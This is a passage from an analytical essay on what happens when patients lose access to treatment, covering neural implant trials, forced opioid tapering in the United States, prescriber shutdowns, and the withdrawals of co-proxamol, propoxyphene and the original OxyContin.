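The reply is weaker for an implant that someone has lived with for years. People who can't remember discussing the end of a trial have hardly made an informed agreement about it. Zhao and Lin add that nobody can know in advance what it will be like to depend on such a device. They accept that the patient's consent was valid when she signed, but doubt that it is still sufficient once the device has become part of how she acts and sees herself. They acknowledge that many treatments change people, so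 they limit their argument to cases with evidence of real dependence or of this kind of integration.

American law also gives trial participants little protection when a company withdraws support. Saver and Saver discuss lawsuits by participants who believed a Parkinson's drug was helping them when Amgen stopped its trials. The consent form had said they could continue for another 24 months, and they alleged that an investigator had promised a continued supply if the drug worked. They lost because the courts treated the form as an agreement with the researchers, not with Amgen. A consent form can thus waive a participant's claim to support, yet any support it promises may not bind the company that controls the product. Fleeting and colleagues suggest that those who withhold maintenance might be liable for negligence. Saver and Saver are less hopeful, since courts usually judge negligence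 by professional custom, which has been to offer little support.

Cost is the more serious objection to Fins's principle. If every trial required lifelong support for its participants, some sponsors would never start one, and future patients would lose treatments that might have helped them. One group of clinicians and ethicists argued that researchers should not even have to pay for removal if this would make research unsustainable. Hansson finds this remarkable because it makes participants' rights depend on the project's budget. He replies that a trial should not take place if the researchers can't afford to respect those rights. He is surely right about removal, which is a single operation with a predictable price. Lifelong maintenance of a device that helped three people in ten is a much larger commitment, so it seems fairer to require a fixed period of support or help in moving to another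 treatment.

In preliminary results from a nationally representative survey, 77% of respondents disagreed that participants alone should be responsible for maintaining a beneficial device after a trial. Fleeting and colleagues report this result without giving the survey's size, and it doesn't show who respondents think should pay.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

George Kouvas, a medical ethicist at the University of Basel who used to develop neural implants, wants consent forms to state the risk of abandonment and manufacturers to write an exit plan from the patient's point of view. He also favors shared technical standards, so that one company can take over where another has stopped. Saver and Saver also recommend common standards, along with a registry of implants and post-study plans funded by money held in escrow. They warn against making the rules for neural implants much stricter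 than those for other treatments, because that could discourage useful research.

Zhao and Lin focus on consent. They propose that researchers ask participants for consent again at intervals, that ethics committees keep reviewing a study for as long as people have its implants, and that leaving a trial should no longer imply consent to surgery. Writing after China approved the first invasive brain-computer interface for routine clinical use in March 2026, they find that Chinese guidelines do not address this problem.

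UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Zhao and Lin say its principles protect mental integrity and cognitive liberty, which might support an objection to unwanted removal. But they also say that regulatory frameworks worldwide have hardly addressed, in any systematic way, whether a patient's earlier consent still covers removing a device.

An exit plan agreed before implantation would set aside money for maintenance or removal and require fresh consent before anyone takes the device out. Renewed consent would have let Leggett refuse removal, but without money for a new battery and someone to maintain the system, the device would have stopped warning her anyway. Shared standards and access to the software would have done more for the headache patients, who already had working implants and needed no further surgery to keep using them.

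## Opioid tapering in the United States

People who have taken an opioid painkiller for years depend physically on the drug and need a doctor willing to keep prescribing it. After 2016, doctors cut the doses of many such patients in the United States or stopped treating them, although the drugs stayed on the market. The doctors often acted under pressure from states, insurers or law enforcement and, by many accounts, without their patients' agreement.

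### How advice became a limit

There was good reason for the pressure. Drug overdoses have killed more than 840,000 Americans since 1999, and prescription opioids caused most of the deaths in the first 15 years, according to *Toward Safer Opioid Prescribing in HIV care (TOWER)*, the report of a trial in HIV clinics. Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022) write in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* that medical educators had encouraged doctors, on limited evidence, to raise doses for chronic pain, while drug companies marketed opioids aggressively.

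In March 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a voluntary guideline for doctors treating chronic pain. It measured opioid doses in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), the amount of morphine that would have the same strength. It advised doctors to weigh the risks and benefits before raising a patient's dose above 50 MME a day, and to avoid raising it to 90 or more unless they could justify doing so.

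This was advice about raising doses, and many patients were already taking more than 90 MME. Some states nevertheless turned the figures into strict limits, a few as low as 30 MME. Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, who had helped write the guideline, objected in June 2019 in *No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing*. They wrote that others had used the 90 MME sentence to justify abruptly ending prescriptions or insurance coverage, which it did not suggest. Doctors and insurers also reportedly applied the guideline to people it had never covered, including patients with cancer pain or sickle cell crises and people taking opioid medication to treat addiction.

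Some doctors stopped treating these patients. Tapering someone from a high dose can take months or years of appointments, and Dowell and colleagues acknowledged that some clinicians may find it easier to refer such patients elsewhere or dismiss them. Doctors also had to consider the consequences for themselves. Fuqua, a patient advocate who takes a high dose herself, told AJMC that many insurers had adopted the 2016 figures and that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) was watching doctors' prescribing. She had listed more than 400 suicides and sudden deaths after forced tapers. The list can't show how common such deaths are or how many would have happened anyway, but it was a reason to investigate.

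### The correction

The FDA (2019) announced on 9 April that it had received reports of severe withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain and suicide among physically dependent patients whose opioids had been stopped suddenly or cut quickly. It ordered new wording on drug labels and advised doctors to cut the dose by generally no more than 10% to 25% every two to four weeks. If the patient got worse, doctors could pause the taper or return to the previous dose, then continue more slowly. The FDA also wanted pain treatment and any necessary mental health support in place before the first cut.

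The Department of Health and Human Services followed in October with a five-page guide for clinicians. It described dose cuts of 5% to 20% every four weeks as common. Quest Diagnostics (2019) quotes the guide's instruction that clinicians "should never abandon patients".

The CDC's 2022 revision of its guideline, *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues), removed the dose figures from the recommendations, though 50 MME still appears in the supporting text. For people who have taken opioids for a year or more, it suggests cuts of 10% a month or slower. The 2016 version suggested about 10% a week, and slower for long-term users.

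If each step is a tenth of the starting dose, a patient on 90 MME a day who cuts 9 MME every week stops in about ten weeks, while one who cuts 9 MME every month takes about ten months. Tapers within the FDA's range take from about two months to about nine, so the fastest it permits is slightly quicker than the weekly pace in the 2016 guideline. All these rates are percentages of the dose, whereas some psychiatrists taper antidepressants in steps based on receptor occupancy.

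There is little evidence for any particular tapering rate. *Trends and Rapidity of Dose Tapering Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioid Therapy* (2019) notes that patients had tolerated dose cuts of 10% a week well, but these patients were volunteers, and specialist teams monitored them closely. Patients who had not agreed to a taper, and whose doctors had little time for them, might not do as well at the same rate.

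### What happened to patients whose doses fell

The largest study, *Associations between stopping prescriptions for opioids, length of opioid treatment, and overdose* (Oliva, Bowe and colleagues, 2020), used records from the Veterans Health Administration, the government health system for military veterans. It covered 1,394,102 patients with an opioid prescription in the year starting October 2012 and followed them for up to two years. Of these, 2,887 died of overdose or suicide. Among patients treated for 30 days or less, those who stopped died of these causes at 1.67 times the rate of those who continued. Among patients treated for more than 400 days, the ratio was 6.77.

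The absolute risk was much less dramatic. In *Data and Design*, a presentation to the National Academies, Oliva and Trafton (2023) reported a death rate over the first 25 days of 20 per 100,000 for patients treated for the shortest time and 104 per 100,000, or about one in a thousand, for those treated for the longest. Deaths rose soon after people stopped opioids and fell over the next three to 12 months. Deaths also rose soon after people started opioids.

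The veterans' study covered people who had stopped completely, whatever their original dose. In *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients* (2021), Agnoli, Xing and colleagues studied dose reductions, using insurance claims for 113,618 people who had taken a stable dose of at least 50 MME a day for a year. They counted a patient as tapered if the dose fell by at least 15%. After a taper there were 9.3 overdose events for every 100 people followed for a year, compared with 5.5 without one. For mental health crises, defined as emergency visits or hospital admissions for problems such as depression, anxiety or attempted suicide, the rates were 7.6 and 3.3. Each additional 10 percentage points in the steepest monthly cut was associated with a 9% higher rate of overdose events and an 18% higher rate of crises. The association between tapering and these events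 remained when the researchers excluded patients who had stopped completely.

The term "overdose events" is misleading because this study also counted alcohol intoxication and drug withdrawal, as UC Davis Health's *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021) explains. Tapering too fast causes withdrawal symptoms almost by definition, so some of the increase came from people who had not overdosed but felt ill enough to go to a hospital. Fenton and colleagues followed tapered patients from the same cohort for longer and also counted overdoses separately. Overdoses, withdrawal and alcohol events together rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per 100 people a year, while overdoses alone rose less, from 2.0 to 2.8.

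### Did the tapers cause the harm?

None of these studies assigned tapers at random, so the people whose doses fell may have differed from the others from the start. Suppose a man on 150 MME a day begins drinking heavily after a divorce. His doctor notices and cuts his dose because alcohol and opioids are dangerous together. Two months later he overdoses. His insurance claims show a taper followed by an overdose, but the drinking may have caused both. This kind of confounding can make a harmless taper look dangerous.

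It can also make stopping look safer than it is, because many people stop opioids when an injury heals. Oliva and Trafton expected to find this in their data but did not. The veterans who stopped had been taking lower doses on average than those who continued, and fewer of them had a mental health diagnosis (43% versus 49%), although slightly more had a substance use disorder. On these measures, the veterans who stopped were not obviously sicker, but the records did not show why or how quickly anyone had stopped.

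Fenton and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by comparing patients with themselves. For 19,377 people who had tapered, they ignored the first 12 months after the taper began and compared the following months with the period before the taper. A person's sex, upbringing and history of addiction are the same in both periods, so they can't explain a difference between them. Overdoses and crises were still about 40% to 50% more frequent in the second year than before the taper, although the researchers had expected tapering to reduce both in the long run.

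This design can't rule out the effect of a divorce or a relapse just before the taper. Oddly, patients who had stopped opioids completely by the second year had no clear increase in overdoses, while those who were back near their original dose overdosed at almost twice their earlier rate. Unstable doses may themselves be dangerous, because people lose their tolerance and then return to the old amount. It may also be that people whose lives were going well were more able to finish a taper. The study's data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

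*Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* (Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues, 2022) is the most careful attempt to remove confounding. The team excluded anyone whose records showed signs of opioid misuse, such as an earlier overdose, an addiction diagnosis or repeated early refills. In Agnoli's cohort, 14% of the tapers involved someone with a recorded drug use disorder. The exclusions left 199,836 people with 415,123 periods of stable treatment, which the team analyzed as though they had come from a randomized trial. They made three copies of each period and assigned one to a stable dose, one to a taper and one to an abrupt stop. They dropped a copy once the patient's real prescriptions no longer matched its assignment, then reweighted the rest to make up for the losses. Without the copies, tapering would look safer than it is, because patients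 have to survive long enough to be tapered.

Over 11 months, 0.96% of people on a stable dose had an opioid overdose or a suicidal crisis, compared with 1.10% of those who tapered, or roughly one extra event for every 670 people tapered. The rate was 1.28% after an abrupt stop, but only 6,886 periods ended that way and the difference could have been due to chance. Among people taking 200 morphine milligram equivalents (MME) or more, tapering was associated with about one extra event for every 256 people. Among those taking 50 to 89 MME, it was not associated with any increase.

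We think this study gives the best estimate for patients without signs of misuse, and it suggests that confounding inflated some of the earlier figures. Its estimate may be slightly low, because insurance claims miss people who die without reaching a hospital. The study also covers modest cuts, since the typical tapered patient was still taking 69% of the original dose after nine months. Even so, a policy that makes people's pain harder to treat needs some benefit to justify it. States and insurers had imposed limits to prevent overdoses, but Larochelle and colleagues found no sign that tapering prevented them.

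Other results suggest that the timing of a taper matters. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* (2025) followed people who had recently become long-term, higher-dose users. Those who began tapering within three months had fewer overdoses over the next year. *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose* (2022), a study in British Columbia, linked stopping to more overdoses, but tapering to fewer among people with an opioid addiction who were not receiving medication for it. These studies have the same weakness as the others. In *Does Opioid Tapering Reduce Long-Term Opioid-Related Harms* (2025), Dhillon, Gou and colleagues found 15 observational studies covering 826,726 people and judged that only ten adjusted appropriately for differences between patients.

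Statistics may not show what role a taper played in a particular death. *Protocol for research examination of individual suicides occurring in chronic pain* (2025) describes a plan to interview bereaved families and read medical records, which nobody had done for suicides after opioid reduction. The United States has no central list of such deaths, so the researchers have to advertise for families.

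### Tapering by agreement

The best randomized evidence comes from the I-WOTCH trial in England, published in JAMA in 2023, which recruited 608 people taking strong opioids for chronic non-cancer pain. Researchers found them through their family doctors' records and invited them by letter. Everyone received ordinary care, a self-help booklet and a relaxation CD. Half were also offered an eight-to-ten-week course, which *Process evaluation protocol for the I-WOTCH study* describes as three days of group sessions, two individual meetings with a clinician, usually a nurse, and up to two phone calls. Participants discussed any change in dose beforehand, and their own doctors kept writing the prescriptions.

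After a year, 65 of 225 people in the course group (29%) had stopped taking opioids, compared with 15 of 208 (7%) in the other group, according to *The Impact of Nonpharmacological Interventions on Opioid Use for Chronic Noncancer Pain*. The two groups reported similar pain. These percentages exclude 175 participants who didn't report their opioid use at 12 months. If all of them were still taking opioids, the rates would be about 21% and 5%, still a fourfold difference.

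The title of the follow-up study by Nichols, Abraham and colleagues (2023), *'It was a joint plan we worked out together'*, comes from one of their interviews and is a fair description of the method. I-WOTCH shows that support helps willing people stop taking opioids without making their pain worse. But most participants on the course were still taking opioids a year later, and nobody made them stop. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether the course would protect someone whose doctor had already decided to end the prescription.

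*Patient Perspectives on Improving Patient-Provider Relationships and Provider Communication During Opioid Tapering* cites a systematic review that found only low-quality evidence on how patients tolerate tapering, all of it from people who had volunteered. A trial that took opioids away from unwilling patients at random would be hard to justify, so the only studies of forced tapers are observational.

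Support doesn't always work, even for volunteers. In a 2024 American trial with 376 participants, four educational sessions did not reduce opioid use significantly more than usual care. A 2026 review, *Behaviour change interventions to reduce opioids in chronic non-cancer pain*, found only 13 studies of this kind of help in primary care, eight of them randomized. Few patients may accept an offer of support. In another 2026 study, *Outcomes of an opioid reduction tool among patients with chronic noncancer pain*, family doctors and pharmacists approached 366 people. Fewer than a third (116) agreed to taper, and 27 were included in the analysis. Among those 27, the median dose fell from 40 to 15 MME in three months, 12 had stopped by nine months, and pain stayed about the same, but the study had no comparison group.

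### When the prescriber is shut down

Patients need a prescriber to taper, but they can lose theirs in a day if the doctor dies or retires, or if the authorities shut down a practice they believe is selling prescriptions. In 2018, a federal strike force began prosecuting doctors in six states in and around Appalachia, and officials realized that each case would leave dependent patients with no one to treat them. The CDC's Opioid Rapid Response Program grew out of that operation and became permanent in 2020.

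The program's main job is to pass on a warning. Investigators tell the CDC that they are about to act against a prescriber, and the CDC tells a few trusted officials in the state's health department. A template written by the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials, ASTHO's *Response Protocol for Disruptions in Access to Opioid Prescriptions*, sets out what the state should do next:

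1. The trusted officials record the expected date, the likely number of patients and the drugs involved, and keep the doctor's name secret.
2. They choose a small team, which looks for other clinicians with room for new patients, prepares a leaflet and puts staff on standby.
3. On the day, agents ask the doctor to surrender the registration needed to prescribe controlled drugs. If the doctor agrees, the loss is permanent, and once the investigators allow it, the state can tell hospitals, pharmacies, crisis lines and the public.
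4. Staff refer patients to new doctors, arrange same-day appointments or short "bridge" prescriptions, and hand out naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose.
5. The team watches death and emergency room records for delayed effects, winds down as requests stop, and reviews how the response went.

Patients are told last, because a warning could alert the doctor under investigation. This means that nobody can begin a taper before the supply ends, so patients have to find another prescriber within days. The CDC has no authority to treat or refer patients and gives the states no money for the response. It says it has received more than 240 notifications and worked with 40 states and territories. It has not published results showing that patients do better when the program is involved, and says it is still exploring ways to evaluate the different responses. According to CDC's *Opioid Rapid Response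 Patient Absorption Interviews*, the agency planned interviews in 2025 about who takes on the displaced patients, who can number in the hundreds after a single case.

The DEA suspended the registration that let David Bockoff, a pain specialist in Beverly Hills, prescribe controlled drugs, and some of his patients did not find another doctor in time. In its order, dated 25 October 2022, the DEA called his registration "an imminent danger to the public health or safety" (DEA's *David Bockoff, M.D.; Decision and Order*). Agents came to his office on 1 November. One patient later told a court that there had been "absolutely no advance notice to prepare" and that most pain doctors were not accepting new patients.

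Danny Elliott, 61, had been in severe pain since an electrocution years earlier. He wrote on Twitter that Bockoff was the third doctor he had lost to the DEA. He and his wife, Gretchen, could not find another doctor, and on 7 November they died by suicide, as VICE's *This Couple Died by Suicide After the DEA Shut Down Their Pain Doctor* reported. Anson's *Pain Patients Challenge DEA's 'Bogus Judicial System'* reports that the suspension left 240 patients without a prescriber and that at least three have since died, including Elliott and a person who had bought opioids elsewhere.

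Three deaths among 240 very ill people do not prove that the suspension raised the death rate, but the timing and Elliott's own words strongly suggest that it played a part in his death. The DEA may have been right about the prescribing. Its case rested largely on allegations that five patients were receiving dangerously high doses, and after a hearing it revoked Bockoff's registration in a decision published in February 2025. But dangerously high doses are a reason to taper patients slowly under another doctor, and the suspension did not provide for that. The Rapid Response Program had existed for two years when the suspension happened, and it is unclear whether it did anything for these patients.

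In June 2024 the authorities at least gave a public warning on the day they acted. The Justice Department announced an indictment against Done Global, an online company that treated adults for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), usually with stimulants such as Adderall. Prosecutors accused two of its executives of arranging prescriptions for more than 40 million pills, many for people who did not qualify, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Digital health executives' arrests could disrupt ADHD treatment, CDC says* (2024). That afternoon, the CDC sent *Disrupted Access to Prescription Stimulant Medications Could Increase Risk of Injury* (2024) to health officials and doctors across the country. The agency estimated that 30,000 to 50,000 patients might lose treatment during a national shortage of the same drugs.

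The CDC was most worried that patients who couldn't get Adderall might buy counterfeit pills. The DEA had found a lethal dose of the opioid fentanyl in seven out of ten of the counterfeit pills it seized and tested. Taking a stimulant every day builds no tolerance to opioids, so one such pill could kill a patient. The CDC therefore recommended naloxone even for people who had never taken opioids. It also asked doctors to help patients find new clinicians, and told pharmacists that the indictment was no reason to refuse every online prescription. The alert offered no emergency supply, and it would have helped little if a patient's family doctor was unwilling to prescribe stimulants.

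States still rely on much the same measures. A Massachusetts *Notice to Providers* (May 2026) warns that patients who lose their prescriber may turn to drugs containing fentanyl. It lists helplines and places to get naloxone, and directs anyone in acute withdrawal to an emergency room.

The opioid cases test whether tapering, or gradually reducing the dose, protects people who have not agreed to it or have no doctor to supervise it.

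## Three painkillers taken off the market

Co-proxamol, propoxyphene and the original OxyContin were taken off the market, whereas the opioids that doctors cut for patients after 2016 stayed on sale. British regulators phased out co-proxamol over three years and kept an exception for people who could not manage without it. In the United States, the FDA had propoxyphene, the opioid in co-proxamol, withdrawn almost at once. The maker of OxyContin replaced its tablet with a harder-to-crush version containing the same drug. All three products can cause physical dependence. How much harm followed depended largely on what people took instead.

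### The co-proxamol phase-out

Co-proxamol combined a low dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) with a weak opioid, dextropropoxyphene. British doctors had prescribed it since 1965 for mild to moderate pain. An overdose could stop a person's breathing or heart, often before they reached a hospital. Between 1997 and 1999, it was the single drug people in England and Wales used most often for suicide, with 766 deaths (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2009, *Effect of withdrawal of co-proxamol on prescribing and deaths from drug poisoning*).

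The Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the government, told doctors of the decision in a letter dated 31 January 2005, *Withdrawal of co-proxamol products and interim updated prescribing information*. The committee had found no robust evidence that co-proxamol worked better than full-strength paracetamol alone. It put deaths involving the drug at 300 to 400 a year in England and Wales, about a fifth of them accidental, and could not identify any group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. It had first warned doctors in 1985, but they kept prescribing the drug widely.

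The letter told doctors not to start any new patients on co-proxamol. Existing patients would switch at their next routine medication review, and doctors were to reassure them that they did not need to stop immediately. An annex listed what to try instead, in order: paracetamol, ibuprofen, the two together, then a different anti-inflammatory drug. If those failed, doctors could add a weak opioid such as codeine, and for the small minority still in pain, an antidepressant or an anticonvulsant. Patients had time to find a replacement, but the letter gave no schedule for lowering their dose.

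The committee first planned to complete the withdrawal in 6 to 12 months. By July the limit had become 36 months, and the licenses ended on 31 December 2007.

### Patients' objections

Anne Begg, the member of Parliament for Aberdeen South, raised the withdrawal of co-proxamol in the House of Commons on 13 July 2005. She declared an interest because she took four tablets a day herself, according to the official record (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*, 2005). She spoke mainly about a constituent, Jonathan Russell, a social worker with ankylosing spondylitis, a form of arthritis that stiffens the spine. Co-proxamol had let him sleep and move freely. His doctor took him off it after the announcement, and in the following months he tried several replacements. None worked, and some made him ill. He was arriving late for work and feared he would have to give up his job.

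Begg argued mainly that the withdrawal was unfair. Regulators usually withdraw a drug because it harms people who take it as prescribed, but they were withdrawing co-proxamol because some people overdosed on it, including people who had never been prescribed it. Someone who lived alone and kept to a safe dose was losing an effective drug because of what others might do. The suggested replacements had risks too, such as stomach bleeding from anti-inflammatory drugs. As a compromise, Begg proposed that doctors try other drugs first, explain the dangers, and prescribe co-proxamol in smaller packs if nothing else helped.

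The health minister replied that the committee had considered smaller packs, better education and tighter rules on who could have the drug. Stronger warnings had already failed. She also cited a family doctor who had cut the number of patients on co-proxamol from 438 to 20, which means that about one in 22 could not switch. BBC News' *Call for painkiller ban 'rethink'* gives an estimate of 1.7 million British patients receiving a prescription each year. At the same rate, nearly 80,000 of them would have had no adequate replacement. This figure is rough, because it relies on one doctor's practice and many of the 1.7 million probably took the drug only occasionally, but the number who could not switch was unlikely to be tiny.

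The minister promised these people named-patient supply, which meant that after the licenses ended, a doctor could still prescribe co-proxamol as an unlicensed medicine to an individual for whom the alternatives had failed. Begg had asked whether the drug would be gone completely, because patients had been hearing that it would. The government had announced the withdrawal in January and was explaining the exception in July, after Russell had spent months on drugs that did not help him.

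### What happened to the exception

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs in Britain, confirmed the arrangement shortly before the deadline. MHRA's *Co-proxamol withdrawal* (2007) told doctors that the maker of the leading brand would keep making the drug to meet clinical demand. Patients still had a legal route to the drug and a supplier, but the arrangement was weak because it relied on doctors to take responsibility for prescribing a drug that the regulator had judged too dangerous to license.

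Begg returned to the subject in 2007 with Howard Stoate, a fellow MP and practicing family doctor. According to BBC News, she said that many doctors would not prescribe unlicensed co-proxamol, even when they thought it was the best treatment, because they would be liable for the consequences. Stoate said doctors should not have to "walk a legal tightrope". The MHRA took legal advice and learned that patients could not relieve a doctor of responsibility by signing a disclaimer. The BBC's *Drug restriction 'hits patients'* reported that, after the licenses ended, some patients complained that they were in pain and that their doctors refused to prescribe the unlicensed drug.

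The drug's price also rose after its license ended, according to PrescQIPP's patient leaflet, *Patient information changes to co-proxamol prescribing*, which describes the drug as poor value. The exception was still in place in 2018, when a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Co-proxamol* confirmed that doctors could prescribe the drug to named patients, although official guidance said it should not be prescribed routinely. By 2022, the guidance asked doctors to help all remaining patients come off it, according to another answer in *Co-proxamol* (Argar, 2022).

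Nobody seems to have published how many people asked for named-patient supply, how many got it, or how long they kept it. One person reported on a patients' forum, in *Is there anyone missing the relief that co-proxamol was able to give*, that they had it from 2008 to 2015. The account is unverified, but seven years is a long time to keep supplying a drug that was meant to be withdrawn within a year.

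### Deaths after co-proxamol

Keith Hawton, a psychiatrist at Oxford who studies suicide, led the main research on the effects of the withdrawal. His team used an interrupted time series, fitting a straight line to quarterly deaths in England and Wales from 1998 to 2004 and extending it past January 2005 to estimate how many people would have died if the trend had continued. They compared this estimate with a line fitted to the deaths that followed. Deaths from co-proxamol were already falling before 2005, so in a simple before-and-after comparison the whole decline would have looked like an effect of the withdrawal.

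The 2009 paper estimated that there were 295 fewer suicides involving co-proxamol than expected during the phase-out, from 2005 to 2007, or 349 fewer deaths including accidental poisonings. The Office for National Statistics later found errors in how it had coded deaths from compound painkillers. Hawton's *Erratum* (2011) lowered the estimates to 226 fewer suicides and 268 fewer deaths in total, and revised the fall in suicides involving the drug from 62% to 48%. The conclusion stood, but the original figures overstate the effect by nearly a third.

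*Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2012) extended the analysis to 2010. At the midpoint of the six years, the old trend predicted 34 suicides a quarter, and the fitted figure was 13. Over 24 quarters, that difference of 21 comes to about 500 fewer suicides, or about 600 fewer deaths when accidents are included. The margin of error for the quarterly difference runs from 8 to 34 suicides, so the six-year reduction in suicides could be below 200 or above 800.

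The next question was whether people had died from other painkillers instead. The table gives the yearly deaths from Hawton and colleagues' data, counting suicides, accidents and open verdicts, in which a coroner could not establish intent. It includes only deaths in which the person had taken a single painkiller, with or without alcohol.

| Year | Co-proxamol | Seven other painkillers |
|---|---|---|
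| 2004 | 230 | 233 |
| 2005 | 157 | 254 |
| 2006 | 81 | 287 |
| 2007 | 61 | 209 |
| 2008 | 34 | 257 |
| 2009 | 26 | 267 |
| 2010 | 10 | 257 |

Deaths from co-proxamol were 220 lower in 2010 than in 2004. Deaths from the other painkillers rose in the first two years and then fell back, but were still 24 higher in 2010. The researchers found no statistically significant increase in deaths from these other drugs. Even if substitution caused all 24 additional deaths, they would have offset only about a tenth of the fall in co-proxamol deaths.

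This happened even though patients switched to other drugs. Over the six years, doctors prescribed 23% more co-codamol (codeine with paracetamol), 19% more tramadol and 16% more paracetamol than earlier trends predicted. In England, prescriptions for oral morphine rose by 35%. Prescriptions for oxycodone, a strong opioid, rose from an average of 69,000 a year before the withdrawal to 527,000 afterwards, and deaths from oxycodone alone rose from about two a year to about eight. The committee had suggested morphine and oxycodone only for pain that kept getting worse, as in cancer. Some patients may have moved from a weak opioid to a strong one, but there is no way to tell how many of these prescriptions went to people who had lost co-proxamol.

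It is harder to show that the withdrawal reduced suicides overall. Total suicides in England and Wales did not fall, which Hawton and colleagues think may be due to the recession that began in 2008. A reduction of 21 a quarter would also be hard to detect among more than 1,100. The team did not examine whether people had turned to methods other than poisoning, but thought a large shift unlikely because people often seem to prefer a particular method. We are persuaded that the withdrawal saved lives, because co-proxamol deaths fell steeply and other poisonings rose little, but the figure of 500 counts only co-proxamol deaths. Hawton and a coauthor had given evidence to the regulator's review of the drug, so they were assessing a policy they had helped to inform.

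Neither paper measured pain, sleep or the ability to work. Russell's difficulties would appear in these data only if he died, so we can't tell from them whether the benefits outweighed the harms to patients like him.

During the phase-out, from 2005 to 2007, when co-proxamol was still available on ordinary prescription, 299 people died after taking it with no other drug except, in some cases, alcohol. An immediate ban would have prevented some of these deaths, but not all, because people had tablets at home. Ireland banned the drug abruptly in January 2006. *Use of analgesics in intentional drug overdose presentations to hospital* (Corcoran, Reulbach and colleagues, 2010) found that hospital visits for deliberate overdoses involving co-proxamol were 84% lower over the next three years than in the three years before. Sales of other prescription compound painkillers rose by 48% in a year, presumably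 because doctors switched their patients. The Irish study counted hospital visits and the English studies counted deaths, so the percentages don't show which approach saved more lives, but the abrupt ban clearly worked faster.

### Propoxyphene in the United States

Dextropropoxyphene is called propoxyphene in the United States. Americans had taken it since 1957, usually as Darvon or as Darvocet, which combined it with acetaminophen. About 10 million people used it in 2009, according to Consumer Reports' *Darvon, Darvocet pulled from market due to potentially fatal heart problems* (2010).

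There had been signs that the drug might be withdrawn. In January 2009 an advisory committee voted 14 to 12 against keeping it on the market. The FDA left it on sale but ordered the manufacturer to study its effects on the heart. For 11 days, healthy volunteers took either 600 mg a day, the highest dose on the label, or 900 mg. Both doses made the heart take longer to reset electrically between beats. The average delay reached about 30 milliseconds on the lower dose, and a delay of more than 20 is a recognized warning sign for dangerous heart rhythms. The study stopped before anyone took more than 900 mg a day.

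On 19 November 2010 the FDA asked companies to withdraw propoxyphene and told doctors to stop prescribing it that day. Doctors were to contact patients taking it, ask them to stop, and discuss other ways to manage their pain. The FDA advised patients to talk to their doctor about stopping and switching, and to report any dizziness, fainting or irregular heartbeat. It also told them to throw the pills away in a sealed bag, mixed with used coffee grounds or cat litter. The FDA did not mention tapering or withdrawal symptoms in the notice, although propoxyphene is an opioid and some people had taken it for years, but Consumer Reports warned readers not to stop abruptly.

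The FDA had a stronger reason to act quickly than the British committee. Most British deaths came from overdoses, so a careful patient could reasonably claim to be at little risk. The American data concerned heart risks in people who took the drug exactly as directed, which made exceptions hard to justify. The results also weakened the case for named-patient supply in Britain, where people were still taking the same opioid. Even so, the FDA could have given patients better help with stopping by telling doctors how to move a dependent patient onto another opioid and then reduce the dose.

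Experts had warned that patients might end up on riskier drugs. Ross-Degnan and Soumerai (1993) had found that after the makers of zomepirac, a non-opioid painkiller, suddenly withdrew it, some of its users moved to painkillers that could be habit-forming. In *Response to Propoxyphene Market Withdrawal*, Jeffery, Morden and colleagues (2020) looked for a similar shift in insurance records, comparing 13,622 people who had received propoxyphene in the three months before it was withdrawn with 9,971 who had received it a year earlier.

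Many of those affected stopped taking opioids abruptly. Adverse events were rare in both groups, with no statistically significant difference between them. The risk from high doses of acetaminophen, which can strain the liver, even seemed to fall. The share of the affected group getting at least 4 grams of prescription acetaminophen a day dropped from 12% before the drug was withdrawn to 2% afterwards, while in the comparison group it rose from 6% to 8%.

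These results are reassuring, but they don't show that stopping abruptly was harmless. The small increase in overdoses and suicidal crises that Larochelle and colleagues linked to tapering would amount to about 20 events among 13,622 people, which ordinary variation between years could easily hide. Insurance records also miss a patient who spends two weeks sweating and sleepless at home without calling a doctor. Jeffery and colleagues concluded that policymakers might do more to support patients through such a change and monitor what happens to them.

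### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a tablet that releases oxycodone slowly over many hours. People who misused the original version could bypass the slow release by crushing it. *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment* (2026) describes how they chewed, snorted or injected it. On 9 August 2010 OxyContin's maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a tablet that was hard to break, crush or dissolve.

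Unlike the other two withdrawals, this one was meant to leave ordinary patients unaffected. Someone who swallowed the tablet whole for back pain could keep doing so. People who had been crushing it lost something, and many of them had no prescription and no doctor to suggest an alternative. Nobody tapered them or offered them treatment as part of the change.

The reformulation of slow-release oxycodone came only three months before propoxyphene was withdrawn, so their effects are hard to separate. Insurance claims for 31.3 million Americans aged 18 to 64 cover both changes. Two years later, the total amount of opioids dispensed, adjusted for strength, was 19% below the level that earlier trends predicted. Dispensing of slow-release oxycodone and propoxyphene fell, as expected. Dispensing of other long-acting opioids rose a little, but other short-acting opioids, the most likely legal replacements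 for propoxyphene, also fell below their trend. There was therefore no general shift to other prescription opioids, though individual patients may well have moved to stronger ones.

Overdoses from prescription opioids in this group fell by 20%, or 1.10 per 100,000 people each quarter. Heroin overdoses rose by 23%, which was only 0.26 per 100,000 because they had been much rarer. The range of uncertainty for the heroin figure just includes no change. Taken at face value, that is about four fewer prescription overdoses for each additional heroin overdose. But everyone in the data had commercial insurance, and people who inject drugs often don't. The data also end in 2012, before fentanyl spread through the heroin supply and made each dose far more dangerous.

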